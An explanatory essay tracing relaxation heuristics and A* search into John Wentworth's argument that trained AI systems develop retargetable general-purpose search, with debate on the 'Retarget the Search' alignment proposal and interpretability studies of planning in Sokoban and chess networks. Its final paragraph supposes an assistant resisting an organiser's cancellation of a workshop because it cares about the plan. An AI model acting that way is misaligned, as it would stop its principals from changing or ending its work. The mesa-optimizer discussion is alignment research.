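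Turner and Wentworth both relax problems, but they drop different constraints. Wentworth keeps the hardest ones to get a first draft. Turner dropped one of the hardest, the difficulty of not knowing what people want, to understand what he was looking for. He advises simplifying a problem until it is only a little confusing, without assuming away all the difficulty. The tactic works badly on questions that nobody has stated clearly, such as free will. Turner says that all his favourite research ideas came from relaxing a problem, but he doesn't say how often the tactic produced nothing useful.

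### Paths, walls and proofs

The loop alternates between searching for solutions and searching for constraints. Wentworth calls the relationship between them duality and illustrates it in the maze talk published by johnswentworth and Bird Concept.

Suppose a maze has its entrance at the top, its exit at the bottom, and a chain of walls from the left edge to the right with only one gap. Every route must go through that gap, so the solver can look for a route from the entrance to the gap and another from the gap to the exit. Knowing about the chain also helps with any other route that crosses it. But finding the chain from scratch may be as hard as solving the maze.

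The solver therefore begins with a rough path from top to bottom that breaks through a few walls. Any chain of walls from left to right must cross this path, and it can do so without leaving a gap only where the path broke through a wall, so the solver looks for the chain there. Once the solver has a chain with few gaps, it knows that a real path must pass through at least one of them. Paths and chains of walls thus block each other. A reader pointed out that almost any set of walls counts as a barrier if one allows enough gaps. Wentworth agreed and said the useful barriers are those with few or narrow gaps.

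Mathematicians do something similar when they alternate between trying to prove a statement and trying to disprove it. One example is the claim that a smooth curve that always rises has a positive slope at every point. One might try to prove it by noting that the average slope between any two points is positive, and that these averages approach the slope at a single point as the two points move together. This proof has a gap, because positive numbers can approach zero, and the gap leads to a counterexample, the curve y = x³, which always rises but has zero slope at x = 0. One might then look for a rising curve with a negative slope somewhere. That search fails because positive averages can't approach a negative number, and this reason also proves that the slope is never negative.

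Duality also applies to the holiday trip. Few journeys within a city will cause trouble, because booking a ride is easy. A planner looking for taut constraints should therefore start with the parts of the trip that can't be made by car.

After the talk, the LessWrong user orthonormal objected that the method can't improve on the worst case. In an N by N maze, the worst-case number of steps grows in proportion to N², because for any algorithm there is some maze where its shortcuts fail. Wentworth answered that real mazes are not designed to be as difficult as possible, and that most real problems have far more than two dimensions. Nobody can draw all the walls of such a problem, so people describe it through low-dimensional constraints, such as a rule that two neighbouring parts of a bridge must connect. Searching for these constraints can be much easier than searching for solutions. For example,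 100 yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ possible states, but there are only 161,700 ways to choose three of them for a constraint to link.

This explains why the method might help with typical problems, but orthonormal is still right about the worst case. Even 3-satisfiability, where each condition involves at most three variables, is NP-complete. SAT solvers routinely handle problems with thousands to millions of variables, yet they struggle with small random ones. Fichte and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how a solver's parts combine to make it efficient.

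## From a planning method to a claim about AI systems

A search program for a maze can use a better estimate than the straight-line distance to the exit. At a junction three squares west and four squares north of the exit, the straight-line distance is 5, but someone who can move only up, down, left or right needs 7 moves even without the walls. The real path can't be shorter than either number, so 7 is the closer and more useful estimate.

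The A* algorithm gives each junction n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the number of moves it took to reach n, and h(n) is the estimated number still to go. A* always explores the junction with the lowest score next. If it took 6 moves to reach the junction above, its score is 6 + 7 = 13. A junction that took 8 moves to reach but is an estimated 3 moves from the exit scores 11, so A* explores that one first. Suppose A* reaches the exit in 15 moves, and every unexplored junction scores at least 15. Since the estimates are never too high, no route through those junctions can be shorter, and A* can stop.

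Pearl showed in 1983 how a program might produce such estimates mechanically. His main example is the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 board. A tile can move to a square only if that square is next to it and empty. Without either condition, each tile can jump straight to its correct square, and the estimate is the number of misplaced tiles. If squares must be adjacent but need not be empty, tiles can slide over each other, and the estimate is the sum of their distances from their correct squares. If squares must be empty but need not be adjacent, the result is a third estimate, which nobody published until 1979, eleven years after A*. Pearl credits several other researchers with developing the same idea independently.

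However, someone still has to find a relaxation that is easy to solve. Letting tiles also jump diagonally relaxes the 8-puzzle, but it gives the program more moves to consider at every step and may not make the puzzle easier. Pearl also cites Marco Valtorta's result that solving the relaxed problems by blind search takes more total work than searching the original problem blindly. Pearl's answer is to look for relaxations that split into separate parts, as when each tile can move to its goal position without disturbing the others.

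A problem can remain hard even after a drastic relaxation. The course notes *03 Heuristic Search* describe a relaxation that drops all preconditions and harmful side effects of actions. The planner must still find the smallest set of actions that achieves all the goals, which is NP-hard. The notes resort to counting unmet goals, which is quick but a poor guide. The instruction to relax the problem is therefore incomplete. Leon Lang made a similar point about Wentworth's post, saying that relaxing a problem already requires some natural way of breaking it up.

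### The argument of August 2022

Wentworth's 2022 post defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. It doesn't have to solve every problem, and it doesn't include gathering information or carrying out the plan. Wentworth's example is Benito, a colleague whose tasks over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and settling neighbours' complaints at a party. Benito did most of these things only once, so he can't have learned a separate set of heuristics for each.

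The argument that trained AI systems will develop something similar has four steps.

1. General methods for producing heuristics exist, and relaxation is one of them. A system can therefore search efficiently on a new problem without having learned heuristics for it in advance.
2. The resulting heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar should start by finding a free slot, whether the plan is a workout, a meeting or a trip to the cinema.
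3. Training favours compact methods. If a method needs fewer of a network's parameters, the others can vary freely, so more settings of the network implement that method and training is more likely to find one. When the training problems are varied, a few general tools take less room than many special ones.
4. Search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may go through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is another route-finding problem. A system that can reuse one search process for every subproblem needs that process to be retargetable, meaning that it can pursue whatever goal it receives.

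Wentworth gives two reasons for the second step. Many constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and limited money, stay the same whatever the goal. Distant parts of the world also tend to affect each other only through a few summary quantities, so controlling those quantities helps with many goals. The 8-puzzle supports the claim within limits. The rule "add up the distances" works for any target arrangement, though the program must know the target to compute the sum. The rule would not help with a different kind of goal, such as visiting every square with tile 5.

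The third step comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and others. The paper introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Wentworth adds an account of how such a search could be efficient. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, suggested another reason to expect trained systems to search: they often face situations unlike any they have met, where memorised answers are useless. Wentworth agreed that the post had missed this point.

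### Changing the goal directly

Wentworth wrote the post to clear up confusion about an earlier one, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which proposes a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". The strategy assumes that a trained AI system contains both a general-purpose search process and a concept of something we would want it to aim for, such as what the user intends. Researchers with good enough tools for reading the network would find both and rewire the search process so that the concept becomes its goal.

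This would solve inner alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goal its designers meant to train into it. It would not solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that is safe to pursue. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth says the strategy isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Researchers would probably also have to repeat the retargeting during training, before a half-formed search process could do harm. Wentworth still values the proposal as a baseline because it removes one hard problem outright, while more complicated schemes tend to move the problem elsewhere.

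The strategy depends heavily on the second step of the argument. If most of a system's skill lies in heuristics that suit only its original goal, those heuristics will not guide its search effectively once it has a new goal.

### Would the heuristics survive a new goal?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought they probably wouldn't. He argued that a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is choosing which plans to consider. Wentworth replied that this describes brute-force search, which A* avoids by using heuristics. Shah answered that A* heuristics are specific to a setting and a goal, so one would have to replace them too. Wentworth responded that relaxation generates them automatically, and that straight-line distance works as a heuristic for any two points in a maze.

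Shah and Wentworth then realized that they had different systems in mind. Shah had been picturing one that runs a single search for a single goal. Training can tune all of that system's heuristics to its goal, so they don't need to be general. Wentworth had been picturing a system that repeatedly calls a search subroutine with different subgoals. Shah asked what retargeting would mean in that case, since some other part of the system must be choosing the subgoals. Wentworth explained that researchers would change only the outermost goal, and the system would still choose its own subgoals.

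Shah accepted this as a plausible design for a trained system, saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, and agreed that the efficiency objection did not clearly apply. Recursion was the main thing Shah had overlooked. Shah still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to the tasks they were trained on and to rely little on search. Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought one could, though the result would be single-minded and quite unlike a normal person, since most people spend most of their time acting on stored answers.

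Shah also preferred other schemes because some of them still work when the tools for reading networks are poor. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and either system can point to a suspicious pattern of activity in the other. Retargeting, however, needs tools that can locate the whole search process. The exchange about heuristics does not address this objection.

Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish combines a retargetable search process with specialised heuristics for judging whether a position is likely to win. Those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be useless if the goal were to maximise the greatest number of pawns it ever has. Finding equally good replacements would probably take a whole new learning process. The goal as worded is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never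 gain more, but the point holds for a goal such as keeping as many pawns as possible until move 40.

The replies to this comment were mostly about generality. One person replied that a system able to handle many kinds of task can't depend as heavily on specialised heuristics as Stockfish does. The commenter answered that general systems are still much better at some things than others, and that people, who are general, build specialised tools for tasks they do badly. He thought a retargeted AI might pursue human values competently and still lose to rivals that kept their original goals. The person replying expected less competition, and thought that people with the necessary tools could retarget all the relevant systems.

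Stockfish is weak evidence about systems trained on many goals, because its designers built it for only one. It is better evidence about how much of a system would have to be rebuilt for a new goal. Some parts, such as the rules for how the pieces move, would carry over to any goal on a chessboard, but its method of evaluating positions would not. Nobody has measured how much of a general AI system's useful knowledge would carry over to a new goal.

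Ivan Vendrov had earlier argued that training does not select for internal search, but Wentworth's post largely changed his mind. He found the existence of general heuristic generators a strong argument, but still rejected the step about compactness. He said the usual explanation is that networks generalise because training favours small weights, which is different from favouring short descriptions. He also argued that if most parameters were free to vary, one should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice performance fell sharply after a reduction of about half. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the parameters free would already be a large effect, and that the free directions may not correspond to individual parameters that one can delete. Bushnaq also had some unfinished mathematics suggesting that small weights and simple descriptions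 are related.

Vendrov also thought that recursion would favour search only in recurrent networks, which run the same computation repeatedly on their own results. Transformers, the usual design for language models, pass each input through a fixed stack of layers. This objection is weaker for language models that reason in writing, because they take their own earlier steps as input and can return to a subproblem as often as they need.

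### Looking inside trained networks

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and others designed a recurrent network that learns to play Sokoban well by trial and error, with no built-in planning algorithm or model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network plans or only behaves as if it did. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's activity which way it would later push a box off each square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions, when drawn on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the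 boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally it took the short route. Editing the third layer's activity made it take the long one 98.8% of the time in the walking levels and 80.6% in the pushing levels, while random edits of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. Editing the first layer worked less well in the pushing levels, succeeding 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random edits.

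Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had already found, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), that a network of this type represents its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

The team's later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of the mechanism. It reports that the network stores its plan in 59 of its 96 channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. A high number in a "right" channel means a box or the agent will move right from that square. Small sets of weights extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so another can replace it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

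Wiping the stored contents of those 59 channels at one step caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved, while wiping the other 37 caused a 10.5% drop. To check whether the difference was due only to the number of channels, the researchers wiped a random 37 of the 59, which still caused a 41.3% drop. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. The main findings held in four other networks they trained separately.

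Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist, which is reasonable because the network builds candidate plans, drops the ones that fail and acts on the rest. The evidence for retargetable search is weaker. The network can handle new arrangements of boxes and targets, and researchers can make it take a different route, but nobody gave it a different kind of goal. Its weights are specific to pushing boxes onto targets, much as Shah would predict. The search is compact, but partly because the designers made the network apply the same weights to every square.

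The Sokoban results are only weak evidence of relaxation. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the network first plans a short route, detects that it is blocked and replaces it with a longer one. This resembles solving an easier problem and then restoring a constraint, but walls send negative signals from the start, so the network may never ignore them. Neither team tested whether the network deals with the hardest constraints first.

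Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet. A ResNet is not recurrent, so this evidence bears on Vendrov's doubt about such networks. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program adds an explicit search, so the researchers studied the network alone, which takes one position as input and gives a probability for every legal move. The study builds on work by Erik Jenner and others, who found evidence in 2024 that this network looks ahead at future moves. Looking ahead is part of search, but it doesn't show that the network could plan for a goal other than winning, or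 that it uses relaxation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. If so, finding a search process and changing its goal might not change what the system does.

The leading models of 2026 solve a wide range of problems, which makes it more plausible that they contain some general problem-solving mechanism. But this breadth doesn't show which algorithm they use, because a system could get the same results from general-purpose search, a large stock of specialised heuristics, or a mixture that changes with the task.

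### Subgoals that leave room for others

In January 2025, Wentworth returned to subgoals in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, written with David Lorell. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. Wentworth and Lorell proposed that instrumental goals come with implicit constraints, because a step is useful only if it doesn't obstruct the other steps of the plan.

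Suppose the organiser of a workshop asks an assistant to arrange lunch. If lunch were all that mattered, the assistant could spend the whole budget on it and fill the lecture hall with tables. But the lunch is part of a workshop, so it has to leave enough money for the speaker and enough room for the audience, even if the organiser never mentions either. The assistant may not know the rest of the plan, but can guess that it will need money and space, because most plans do. This reuses the second step of the 2022 argument, but shared constraints now serve to keep subgoals compatible as well as to guide the search.

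The idea is attractive for AI safety because a system that treated its task as one part of a larger plan would have a reason to leave resources and options for everyone else. But the implicit constraints protect only what the larger plan needs. An assistant who cares about the workshop will leave money for the speaker, but has no such reason to accommodate a rival event that needs the same hall. If the organiser tried to cancel the workshop, caring about it could even give the assistant a reason to resist. The proposal therefore still needs to specify whose plans the system should leave room for, and what it should do when those people change their minds.
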